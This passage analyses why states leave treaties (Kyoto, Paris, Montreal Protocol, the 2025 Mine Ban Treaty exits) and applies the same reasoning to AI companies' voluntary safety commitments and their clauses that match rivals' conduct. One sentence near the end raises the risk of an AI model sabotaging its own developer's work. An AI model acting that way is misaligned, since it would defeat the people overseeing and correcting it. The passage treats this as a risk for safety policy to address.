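Canada did not meet its target under the Kyoto Protocol. It had promised to cut emissions to 6% below the 1990 level, but by 2005 they were 25% above it. Canada announced its withdrawal in December 2011, and the exit took effect a year later, just before the first set of targets expired. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a 30% penalty, but it could avoid this by declining to accept a target for that period.

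Japan, Russia and New Zealand stayed in the Kyoto Protocol but accepted no emissions target for 2013–2020. The emissions figures below are Barrett's and exclude forestry and other land use.

| Party | First limit, relative to base year | Emissions in 2005, relative to base year | Gap (percentage points) | Second target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | −6% | +25.3% | 31.3 | No, withdrew |
| New Zealand | 0% | +24.7% | 24.7 | No |
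| Australia | +8% | +25.6% | 17.6 | Yes |
| Japan | −6% | +6.9% | 12.9 | No |
| Switzerland | −8% | +1.7% | 9.7 | Yes |
| Norway | +1% | +8.8% | 7.8 | Yes |
| European Community | −8% | −1.5% | 6.5 | Yes |
| Russia | 0% | −28.7% | −28.7 | No |

The countries that avoided a second target were generally those far above their limits. Australia accepted one, but it was above its limit only if land use is excluded. Russia was an exception because it avoided a second target even though its limit required no cuts, its emissions having collapsed along with the Soviet economy.

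This pattern suggests that governments were responding mainly to their own costs. Japan and Russia had refused a second target by the end of 2010, a year before Canada announced its exit, so Canada cannot have caused their refusals. Japan and Russia did complain that the United States and China had no limits. The American decision of 2001 probably made later refusals easier to defend, but only Australia's, in 2002, came soon after it.

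### The American exits from Paris

The 100-state example suggests why an exit might not spread. When one state leaves a large treaty, the others are worse off, but the next still gains 1.5 by leaving, the same as before. Some may even cut more, because a state has more reason to cut when others cut less if each extra unit of pollution does more damage than the last (Barrett 1999, *International Cooperation and the International Commons*). Leakage has the opposite effect, because businesses in the remaining countries must compete with rivals that face no limits.

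The Paris Agreement is a clearer test than Kyoto because the United States has left it twice. Countries set their own targets under Paris and face no penalty for missing them. The United States joined in 2016, announced in June 2017 that it would leave, and formally left on 4 November 2020. President Joe Biden brought the country back in February 2021. President Donald Trump ordered a second withdrawal in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026.

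No other country left after either American exit. André Corrêa do Lago, who presided over the 2025 climate summit, said in November 2026 that no country had followed the United States out of Paris or asked to leave the 1992 UN climate convention (Folha de Pernambuco, *COP30 fortaleceu multilateralismo, diz Corrêa do Lago*, 2026). The United States is also due to leave that convention, under which Paris operates, in 2027 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31*, 2026). The 2026 summit in Turkey opened with 197 nations represented and the United States absent for the second year in a row (Gelles and Friedman, *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks*, 2026).

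Remaining in the Paris Agreement is weak evidence of a government's commitment, because the agreement requires so little. A government could stay in while abandoning its plans, so emissions are a better test. KSL's *US is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026) describes a UN Environment Programme report on emissions in 2025, the year Trump ordered the second withdrawal. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes, while the other large economies among the top 20 each cut their emissions or slowed their growth. Emissions rose in 124 countries, and the United States accounted for 70% of the combined increase.

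Other large economies have shown little sign so far of copying the American change of policy, but one year is too short to rule this out, since power stations and factories last for decades. The report's estimate of future warming if countries keep their promises rose by about 0.1°C, partly because it no longer included American promises.

A state also gains little by being the first to leave a climate agreement. It saves money, but it does not acquire a weapon or technology that other states must quickly match. The fear of leaving second is therefore weaker than it was during the nuclear test moratorium. The main problem with the Paris Agreement is that countries can stay in it and do too little.

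Barrett (2016) summarises an experiment that he and the economist Astrid Dannenberg ran on a similar system of voluntary pledges. Groups set a joint target, and each player pledged a contribution. A review process led players to set higher targets and make larger pledges but did not increase what they gave. They gave less than full cooperation required but more than purely self-interested players would have given.

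### Trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators, aerosols and foams. It banned members from importing these chemicals from non-members, and later from exporting to them. Osmani and Tol acknowledge that the standard coalition model can explain free riding but not the protocol's high membership. The model leaves out trade penalties such as these bans.

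Suppose that in the 100-state example members stop trading certain goods with non-members, and each lost trading partner lowers a state's payoff by 0.05. A non-member loses this trade with every member, and a member loses it with every non-member. With these restrictions, a state's best choice depends on how many others have joined.

| Other states in the treaty | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
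|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14.55 | 19.00 |
| 50 | 46.05 | 47.50 |
| 65 | 61.80 | 61.75 |
| 80 | 77.55 | 76.00 |
| 99 | 97.50 | 94.05 |

A state does better inside the treaty only when at least 65 others have joined. With full membership, a state that leaves saves 1.5 but loses 4.95 in trade. States therefore need to be confident that enough others will join, because once they do, free riding no longer pays off. As Barrett explains, sanctions can make participation a coordination game even though the underlying pollution problem remains a prisoner's dilemma.

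A minimum participation rule solves the problem of who goes first. Suppose the treaty and its trade ban take effect only when 66 states have ratified. A state that ratifies early risks nothing, because it need not cut emissions or give up trade until 65 others have joined. The Montreal Protocol, which took effect in January 1989, had such a rule. It required 11 ratifications from countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals in 1986.

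Like Montreal, Kyoto had a participation rule, but it had no penalty for states that stayed out. The rule meant that early members would not have to act alone, but it also let states whose ratification was essential demand concessions. Under Montreal, a state that held out could expect to lose trade once the others went ahead.

The trade ban also makes a single exit less dangerous. In the example, 34 of the 100 members could leave without giving the remaining 66 a reason to follow. If one more left, the rest would do better outside and the treaty would collapse. Defection therefore spreads when membership is close to the minimum. It is also more likely to spread if several governments doubt the treaty at the same time, since each may expect the others' departures to push membership below the minimum.

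Montreal's success had other causes besides trade restrictions. The United States had already banned most uses of CFCs in aerosols in 1978, and chemical companies were developing substitutes. American officials estimated in the 1980s that the health benefits of protecting the ozone layer greatly exceeded the cost of replacing CFCs. A state that gains by acting alone does not face a prisoner's dilemma. The hardest part was probably bringing in countries with less money and less to gain.

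In 1990, rich countries set up a fund to cover poorer countries' costs of complying with the Montreal Protocol. Barrett argues that this changed the cooperation problem from getting rich countries to cut their own emissions to getting them to pay for cuts elsewhere. According to the OECD, the protocol was unusual in linking trade measures with finance, scientific review and compliance procedures. By the late 1990s, 163 countries had ratified it.

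The effect of trade is therefore difficult to isolate. *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) finds that trade liberalisation was associated with faster ratification of amendments to the protocol. That fits the theory, but countries that open their markets may also be more willing to join treaties for other reasons.

Greenhouse gases would be harder to control this way. A government can identify a shipment of CFCs, but nearly every traded good involves some carbon emissions. Barrett points out that two identical products from the same country can have very different carbon footprints, depending on how their makers got their electricity. Border taxes could offset leakage, but governments would have to estimate these footprints and would still face free riding. Broader trade sanctions would be simpler to design and could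 deter free riders, but they might lack legitimacy, and other states might doubt that anyone would impose them.

Threats of this kind do work in trade itself. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The EU prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including Florida citrus, for December 2003. President George W. Bush removed the steel tariffs shortly before the EU's were due to begin. The EU's threat was believable because it was legal and the EU had an interest in carrying it out.

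A climate treaty would need a penalty that its members were equally willing to impose. Even then, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) conclude in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that linking trade to the supply of a global public good produces a coordination game at best.

### Known and uncertain thresholds

The threat of a climate disaster could serve as the penalty instead. Suppose all countries know that disaster will follow if their total cuts fall short of a certain amount. If the others are doing just enough to avoid it, a country that cuts less causes the disaster and suffers along with everyone else. Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that this threat then enforces the agreement. If the threshold is uncertain, however, each country can hope that its own small shortfall will make no difference.

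Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this with 50 groups of ten students in Germany. Ten groups played each version of the game. Each player had €11 to buy poker chips for the group, up to ten at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group contributed fewer chips than the threshold, each player lost €15, partly from a separate €20 fund.

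In the simplest version, everyone knew that the threshold was 150 chips. Not counting the €20, each player would finish €12.50 ahead if everyone contributed 15 chips and €4 behind if nobody contributed. Both outcomes are equilibria, the second because no player could prevent the loss alone.

In the other versions, a computer drew the threshold from a range centred on 150 after the players had contributed. If the group is contributing enough to be safe, a player who withholds one of the expensive chips saves €1 but loses €0.05 in benefits, a net gain of €0.95. Withholding it also adds a risk of losing €15. With a range of 10 chips, that risk is one in ten, an average loss of €1.50, so the player should contribute. The average loss falls to €0.75 with a range of 20 chips, so the player should withhold the chip. The gain and the average loss are equal at a range of 15 / 0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

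Before contributing, players proposed a group target and pledged an amount of their own, though neither was binding.

| Possible threshold (chips) | Average loss from withholding one chip, if the group is just safe | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who honoured their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.00 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
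| 135–165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The results changed sharply when the range widened from 10 to 20 chips, as the theory predicted. In the 145–155 version, the six groups that were not certain to be safe still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding catastrophe. In the 140–160 version, no group avoided it. The players' pledges became less reliable once they had a reason to break them, although they were no less able to communicate.

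Uncertainty about where the threshold lay mattered far more than uncertainty about the damage. In an earlier experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg had found that players cooperated about as well when they did not know exactly how much they would lose as when they did. Governments may therefore agree that a disaster would be terrible and still fail to prevent it.

Barrett and Dannenberg cite estimates that the polar ice sheets could become unstable at some carbon dioxide concentration between 350 and 550 parts per million. That range seems too wide for fear of the threshold to produce much cooperation on its own, so they argue that a climate treaty needs an enforcement mechanism like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. The experiment cannot measure how governments would respond, because students played a single round for small sums, while countries can watch one another's emissions and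 adjust over many years.

Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, used a ten-round game to test whether better information partway through could help. The 240 participants played in groups of six and began with $40 each. In every round, a player could contribute $0, $2 or $4. If a group missed the threshold, its players lost 90% of their remaining money.

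Some groups knew throughout that they had to contribute $120 to avoid catastrophe. The others initially knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. In round six, some of these groups learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. Only the narrower range increased cooperation and reduced the chance of catastrophe, though not reliably. By then a group could contribute at most another $120, so one that had contributed nothing in the first five rounds could no longer reach the $132 needed to be certain of safety.

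## Five neighbours leave the Mine Ban Treaty

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, also called the Ottawa Convention, forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person touches or comes near them. It took effect in 1999, and no state left for more than 26 years, until Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left within eight weeks of each other. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that no humanitarian disarmament treaty has lost more members. The five governments were mostly reacting to Russia, and they planned much of their exit together. This makes their exits a weaker example of one defection setting off others than they seem when compared with the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, which no other state followed.

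### From cluster munitions to landmines

Lithuania had already left a related treaty, the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area. In its withdrawal notice of September 2024, reproduced in the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2024), Lithuania said it had signed early in the hope that the other states of the region would follow. Estonia, Latvia, Finland, Poland and Russia never joined, so Lithuania was the only one of the six bound by the ban, and the others could not follow it in withdrawing. Its withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025, according to the United Nations' *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2025).

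Twelve days later, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. In the Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian and Polish Ministers of Defence*, they argued that the threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed more freedom to choose weapons. Finland took two more weeks to decide, according to Baltic Sentinel's *Baltic States and Poland Withdraw from Ottawa Treaty on Anti-Personnel Mines*, and on 1 April the Finnish prime minister announced that Finland would leave too.

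| State | Joined | Gave notice | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | May 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | July 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | May 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | January 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | December 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

These dates come from the United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, a list of the states that have joined and left the treaty.

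Poland's notice, in the United Nations' *Poland* (2025), condemns Russia and Belarus and argues that hostile states could exploit "the military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint". Lithuania told the UN Security Council that Russia had never joined the treaty and had used mines extensively in Ukraine, according to a document that the United Nations (2025) circulated. Both governments were describing the position of a state that complies alone. But the state they feared was Russia, an outsider whose restraint the treaty had never promised them. (Belarus has been a member since 2003, though Poland's notice does not accuse it of laying mines.)

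The exits have already led to plans for new mines. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) summarises the latest Landmine Monitor, the yearly report of the campaign that promoted the treaty. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers, starting in 2026, and Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028. Poland's purchase alone would equal about a quarter of the at least 55 million mines that the treaty's members have destroyed.

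### Notice periods and the wartime bar

A member of the Mine Ban Treaty may leave for any reason, but it must explain its reasons in full to the other members, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council. The exit takes effect six months later. If the member is in an armed conflict then, it stays in the treaty until the conflict ends.

Other treaties set different withdrawal terms. A state leaving the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects investment in energy, must give a year's notice. The Geneva Conventions, which protect the victims of war, also require a year's notice, and a state that gives notice during a conflict cannot leave until peace returns. If a state expecting an attack gives notice in peacetime and is invaded five months later, it can still leave the Geneva Conventions when the year is up, but it remains bound by the Mine Ban Treaty until the war ends.

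The bar on wartime withdrawal stops a state from dropping the ban just when mines become most useful, so a state that fears war has a reason to leave early. Suppose membership is worth 1 a year to a government in peacetime, through its standing with allies, and having mines would be worth 30 in a war. If the government could leave on the day of an invasion, it would stay until then. Under the bar, it gains 1 by staying another year but loses 30 if war breaks out, so it should leave once the yearly chance of war is above 1 in 30, or about 3%.

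Now suppose the treaty required six months' notice but let an exit take effect during a war. If mines were worth 10 in the first six months of fighting and 20 after that, a member still in the treaty when war began would lose only 10. It could therefore wait to leave until the yearly chance of war reached 10%.

Production delays also favour leaving early, because a member needs time to get mines as well as time to leave the treaty. Finland's factories will not start making mines until about two years after its exit, so a Finnish government that waited for clear signs of an attack would have been too late even without a notice period.

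Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, explains that governments are more willing to join a treaty, and may accept deeper commitments, if an exit clause makes it easy to leave when the deal turns out badly. Once the treaty is in force, however, the same clause encourages members to leave, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. Other members may expect this and put less effort into complying. Strict exit rules reduce that danger, but they can deter states from joining, or lead members to break the treaty if compliance becomes unexpectedly burdensome.

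Both halves of his argument apply to the five. Poland signed in 1997 but ratified only in 2012, the year Finland joined. Governments that hesitated this long might never have joined a treaty they could not leave, though the delays do not prove it. Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, accused the five of opportunism. Mines Action Canada (2025) quotes her as saying they showed "remarkably bad faith" by leaving a treaty about the conduct of war as soon as war seemed possible. The five could reply that they had to leave before any war began, because a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing state is at war.

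### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine is a member of the treaty but could not leave because it was already at war. Instead, it declared in a notice dated 18 July 2025 that it had suspended the treaty the day before, in accordance with the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets general rules for treaties between states (United Nations, *Ukraine*, 2025).

Ukraine's notice cites no article, and neither of the likely ones fits well. A state may suspend a treaty if another member has seriously violated it, but Russia is not a member. A fundamental change of circumstances can release a state, but Helfer notes that this rule is very narrow and does not cover a change the parties foresaw. The Mine Ban Treaty's drafters foresaw war, since they wrote a rule about leaving during one.

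Human Rights Watch, which helped found the campaign for the ban, calls Ukraine's suspension of the treaty unlawful in *Landmines* (2026) and reports that Ukraine has bought, made and used new mines, some of them delivered by drone. The Russian state news agency TASS agrees that the suspension is unlawful. Its *Kiev produces, uses prohibited mines in breach of its commitments* (2026) reports that a meeting of the treaty's members found no right to suspend it.

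Helfer expects strict exit rules to lead to violations, as they did in Ukraine. The bar on leaving kept Ukraine in the treaty but did not stop it from using mines. A government that expected to do the same without being punished would have less reason to leave early, and in the calculation above it could stay in the treaty at almost any risk of war. The five left anyway, perhaps because they wanted to build factories and train troops before a war, which a secret or sudden breach would not have allowed.

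Helfer objects to treating exit and breach as the same kind of defection. When a state leaves lawfully, the other members cannot punish it under the treaty or respond with violations of their own, but the departing state loses its vote and its influence over how the treaty develops. Ukraine is breaking the treaty's rules but remains a member. Lithuania chose to leave, and had to defend its "sovereign decision" in December 2025 at one of its last meetings as a member.

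### How often states leave

Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, or about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. Since 1975, a state had left a multilateral treaty every ten days on average.

These exits were concentrated in a few treaties. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, only 191 (3.5%) had lost a member. Older treaties were more likely to have lost one, and 14% of those from 1945–1949 had. Helfer infers that a few treaties turn out badly for many members, who then leave in groups.

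Many of the withdrawals Helfer counted meant little politically, because governments were clearing out obsolete agreements or leaving an old treaty to join its replacement. His examples of group exit include treaties on road signals and on measuring ships, where states may simply have been moving to a new standard. The five states left the Mine Ban Treaty while it was still in active use and did not replace it with anything, and exits of that kind are much rarer than Helfer's totals suggest.

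*Hello, Goodbye*, by Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas (2019), covers withdrawals from international organisations rather than treaties. They found about 200 withdrawals across 493 organisations since 1945. States were more likely to leave when their preferences had moved away from those of other members, when other states had left, and when an important member had gone first. Nationalist governments were not the main cause.

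That is the best statistical evidence that exits can spread. But when similar states leave at around the same time, they may be influencing one another or responding to the same event, and it is hard to tell which from such data.

### A threshold model of exit

The sociologist Mark Granovetter used threshold models in 1978 to explain how riots start. In a version for treaties, each state leaves once a certain number of others, its threshold, have left. Suppose five states have thresholds of 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3. The first leaves without waiting for anyone. Its exit leads the two states with thresholds of 1 to leave. Three states have then left, which is enough for the last two to follow.

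If the first state's threshold rises from 0 to 1, no state leaves. The other four states' thresholds are unchanged, but no state is willing to go first.

| Thresholds | What happens | States that leave |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 | One leaves, then two, then the last two | 5 |
| 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 | Nobody starts | 0 |
| 0, 2, 2, 2, 3 | One leaves and nobody follows | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1, 4, 4 | Three leave and the other two stay | 3 |

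A treaty can therefore look secure for decades and then lose several members after a small change in one member. The others would have trouble predicting this, because governments do not publish their thresholds for leaving.

In the model, states act one at a time. If they can act together, they don't need a first mover. In the second row, the four states with the lowest thresholds could announce their exits jointly. Each would then have three others leaving with it, which is as many as any of the four needs, and the fifth would follow.

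One reason a government might want others to leave the treaty with it is to share the criticism. Suppose mines are worth 3 units to each of the five states, and leaving draws criticism that does 10 units of harm in total, split equally among the states that leave.

| States leaving together | Cost of criticism to each | Net gain to each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | −7.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | −2.0 |
| 3 | 3.3 | −0.3 |
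| 4 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

No state would leave alone. Three states that left together would regret it, but four would gain. A state farther from Russia that valued mines at only 1 would need at least ten others to leave with it. So a large group can leave together without other states following.

### Coordination and a common threat

The events of 2025 fit a coordinated exit better than a chain reaction. Four ministers made their recommendation in a single statement, and the three Baltic states gave notice on the same day. The ministers described their borders as one eastern flank of NATO, so each may have cared about what the others could do to defend that flank. Finland came closest to following other states, since it announced its decision two weeks after theirs. But it faced the same neighbour, and that was a short time to weigh such a decision.

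The governments' stated reasons also suggest that they left because of Russia. Poland was the last of the five to give notice, and its notice does not mention the other four exits. A government might not admit to following others, but Poland also had little to fear from the other four. Latvia would gain no advantage over Estonia by acquiring mines, and neither would threaten Poland. The order in which the five left therefore gave none of them an advantage over the rest.

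Russia had never joined the treaty, so it had not switched from complying to defecting. But a Baltic or Polish government was now more likely to have to fight Russia, and so had more to lose by complying while Russia did not. The five were early movers in the sense that they were leaving before a war they feared, rather than before one another.

The Russian threat does not fully explain the withdrawals. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but the five waited until 2025 to leave. They may have waited partly because no government wanted to face the criticism alone for being the first to quit a treaty that nobody had ever left. Norway, a NATO member that also borders Russia, has stayed in the treaty.

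Critics objected to the exits but had no way to penalise the five states. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) reports that the treaty's president accepted an appeal from 101 Nobel laureates in June 2025. Diena.lt's *JT* reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, later urged the five to rejoin. Nobody could credibly threaten to lay mines in response, since mines in Portugal or Japan would not harm Poland.

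By late November 2026 no sixth state had left. The Marshall Islands, Tonga and Lebanon had joined since March 2025, so membership had fallen only from 164 to 162. Lebanon had long cited its security situation as a reason to stay out, but it joined on 1 May 2026 during an armed conflict on its territory, according to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026). Its decision shows that danger does not always drive governments away from the ban. But Lebanon already had large minefields to clear, and it reported in 2009 that it had never produced mines, so it probably had less to give up than Poland.

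### Treaties that nobody fights for

The exits also faced little resistance at home. Lithuania's parliament voted 107 to none to leave, with three abstentions, according to Babel's *Lithuania to withdraw from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention*. The lower house of Poland's parliament voted 413 to 15 to leave, according to prm.ua's *Poland Exits Convention Prohibiting Use of Anti-Personnel Mines* (2025).

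In *The Breakdown of International Treaties*, Nzelibe (2018) argues that treaties ratified by consensus are often more fragile than those ratified after a hard political fight, which suggests why a popular treaty might have so few defenders. The groups that win such a fight have invested money and organisation in the treaty, and they will fight again if someone threatens it. A treaty that passes easily has no such groups behind it, because its benefits are spread thinly and few people can tell in advance who will bear its costs.

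He mainly compares trade agreements with investment treaties. Trade agreements set exporters against industries that want protection, and they often pass legislatures by narrow margins, but the World Trade Organization (WTO) has kept its members. Investment treaties, which protect foreign investors' property from seizure, usually passed with hardly any opposition, but several governments abandoned or renegotiated them after losing cases to investors.

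Nzelibe also thinks that many consensus treaties are less mutual than they appear. A rich country that signs an investment treaty usually promises only what its own laws already require, while the poorer country accepts a real constraint. If the poorer country breaks the treaty, the rich one cannot easily respond in kind. Trade is different, because each side can raise tariffs against the other. The Mine Ban Treaty resembles an investment treaty in that its members cannot usefully retaliate against one that leaves. It also constrained a country bordering Russia much more than one that expected no invasion.

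But the treaty is a doubtful case for his theory. Nzelibe limits his argument to treaties that courts or tribunals can enforce, and no court had ruled against any of the five over mines. The treaty also had organised support from a campaign that won the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize and includes more than 1,400 groups. The lopsided votes show how parliaments felt when they left, but they are weak evidence of how hard anyone had fought over joining. With a war next door, the five might have left even a treaty they had joined after a bitter political fight.

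Trade has also become a weaker example since he wrote. The United States blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals body until, in December 2019, it could no longer hear cases. A government that loses a case can now avoid a final ruling by appealing to a body with no judges. Members have stayed in the WTO, as his theory predicts, but the United States disabled the organization's main means of enforcement without leaving.

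## AI companies' safety commitments from 2023 to early 2026

Since 2023, the companies that train the most capable AI models have promised to test their models for danger and to hold back any they cannot make safe. For most of that time no court could make them comply, so their promises were like treaties with no enforcer. Each company may be better off if all of them take precautions, since one company's disaster could bring harsh regulation on the whole industry. But safeguards take months of work, and a company that skips them can release its next model sooner.

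### The White House and Seoul commitments

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments at the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have outside experts help test models before release and to protect model weights, the numbers set during training that a thief would need to run a copy of the model. The commitments contained few deadlines and were meant to last until laws covered the same issues.

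In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Companies may have good reason to keep their security measures secret, so those that scored zero may still have had some. But their rivals could not check whether they had kept this promise, and so had little reason to rely on it.

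At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more signed later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In the framework, each company had to set its own level of intolerable risk. It promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below that level.

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published frameworks. Ten of the sixteen companies that signed at the Seoul summit are on the list, along with two of the four that signed later. The Seoul signatories missing from it include Mistral, a French developer, and Zhipu, a Chinese one. Elon Musk's company xAI is on the list, but it had only a draft ready for the Paris summit and published the final version about six months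 later.

A count of frameworks tests only the easiest part of the promise. Nobody can know whether a company would stop until one of its models becomes too dangerous for its safeguards, and the company itself decides when that has happened. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect high compliance with a commitment this shallow.

### Clauses that match a rival's conduct

Some frameworks contain matching clauses, as the London naval treaty of 1930 did. In April 2025, OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this line.

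The full clause, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, is narrower than the announcement suggests. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released such a system. It may then lower its safeguards only in the area of capability concerned, such as biology or hacking, and only if it meets three conditions:

- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
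- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to show this.

In ordinary reviews, OpenAI's safety advisers also consider the risk that other companies' models already pose when they judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The framework does not apply the three conditions to these reviews, so a careless rival could influence a release without OpenAI publicly acknowledging it.

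A matching clause can deter a rival from dropping its safeguards. Suppose that every quarter for two years, two companies receive the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier. If both keep their safeguards, each earns 3 × 8 = 24. If one drops them while the other has promised to keep its own unconditionally, the defector earns 5 × 8 = 40. But if the other company drops its safeguards too after half a year, the defector earns only 5 × 2 + 1 × 6 = 16.

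If the other company takes a year to confirm the defection and respond, the defector earns 24, the same as if it had complied. Any longer delay makes defection profitable. OpenAI's promise to confirm rigorously reduces the risk of reacting to a false report, but it also gives a defector more time. OpenAI would also keep its safeguards above the defector's, so the defector would retain part of its advantage.

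The threat also works only against a company that wants its rivals to have safeguards. A company that thinks the dangers are exaggerated may want OpenAI to use the clause, because it prefers a race in which nobody has safeguards, much as Japan came to prefer a naval race to the treaty ratios.

The same clause can lead other companies to defect after one does. Any developer can trigger it, including one that never made a commitment, just as France or Italy could trigger the London treaty's clause without having accepted its limits. Suppose a newcomer releases a model that creates a 10% chance of disaster each year. An established developer that then loosens its safeguards adds half a percentage point, which it may consider too small to matter. If ten developers do this for the same reason, together they raise the risk to 15%.

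OpenAI's third condition limits how far this can go. If every developer stays safer than the one it is responding to, none will fall below the newcomer, though all may end up just above it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a looser clause. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary, quotes a footnote that was added to the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in October 2024 and was still there in May 2025. Under it, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, or was about to. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government for regulation, but not to stay safer than the rival. Two companies with this clause could keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other's cuts, or to cuts they expected.

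Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, adopted broader wording in February 2025. It wrote that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". This condition could apply to the whole framework rather than one area of capability, and it does not specify how many other developers would have to lack similar protocols.

The argument for matching rivals' safeguards is strongest for security against theft, which Google DeepMind (2025) called a collective-action problem. If five developers have equally dangerous models and a thief needs only one, the thief will target the least secure developer, and the other four will achieve little by improving their defences. Security is then a stag hunt, because strong defences are worth much only if every developer adopts them. But a rival's carelessness is a poor reason to loosen safeguards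 against a model sabotaging its own developer's work, since that danger is no smaller when the rival's model might do the same.

A company's safety framework can also depend on what its rivals do even if it has no clause about matching them. In version 1.1 of its *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta promised to stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and it could not reduce the risk. It defined its lower thresholds by how much a model would help someone carry out an attack. If Meta compares that help with what people can already do using other companies' models, a rival's careless release makes Meta's model look safer.

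### Anthropic's pause pledge and its replacement

The first version of Anthropic's policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into "AI safety levels", with stricter safeguards at each higher level (Anthropic 2023). The levels were loosely based on those that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could not meet the safeguards required for the models it was able to build, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It planned to test for danger each time the effective computing power used to train a model grew fourfold, and to set its warnings early enough that it could stop in time.

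In a footnote to this first policy, Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. The company allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, said the company was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the pause pledge perhaps the policy's most notable part.

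By May 2025, Anthropic's policy gave it more options before it had to stop. If it could not immediately meet the required standard, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed too, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until it met the security standard.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans include new security research, closer monitoring of its AI development and a public report on its models' risks every three to six months. Anthropic said it could not commit to following the stricter industry standards alone. Its remaining promises to delay depend on its competitors and cover only "highly capable"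 models. For now, that means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018–2024, into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that case | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
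| A competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close and at least one competitor lacks strong safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row follows from the others, and it describes the situation that most worries people who fear an AI race.

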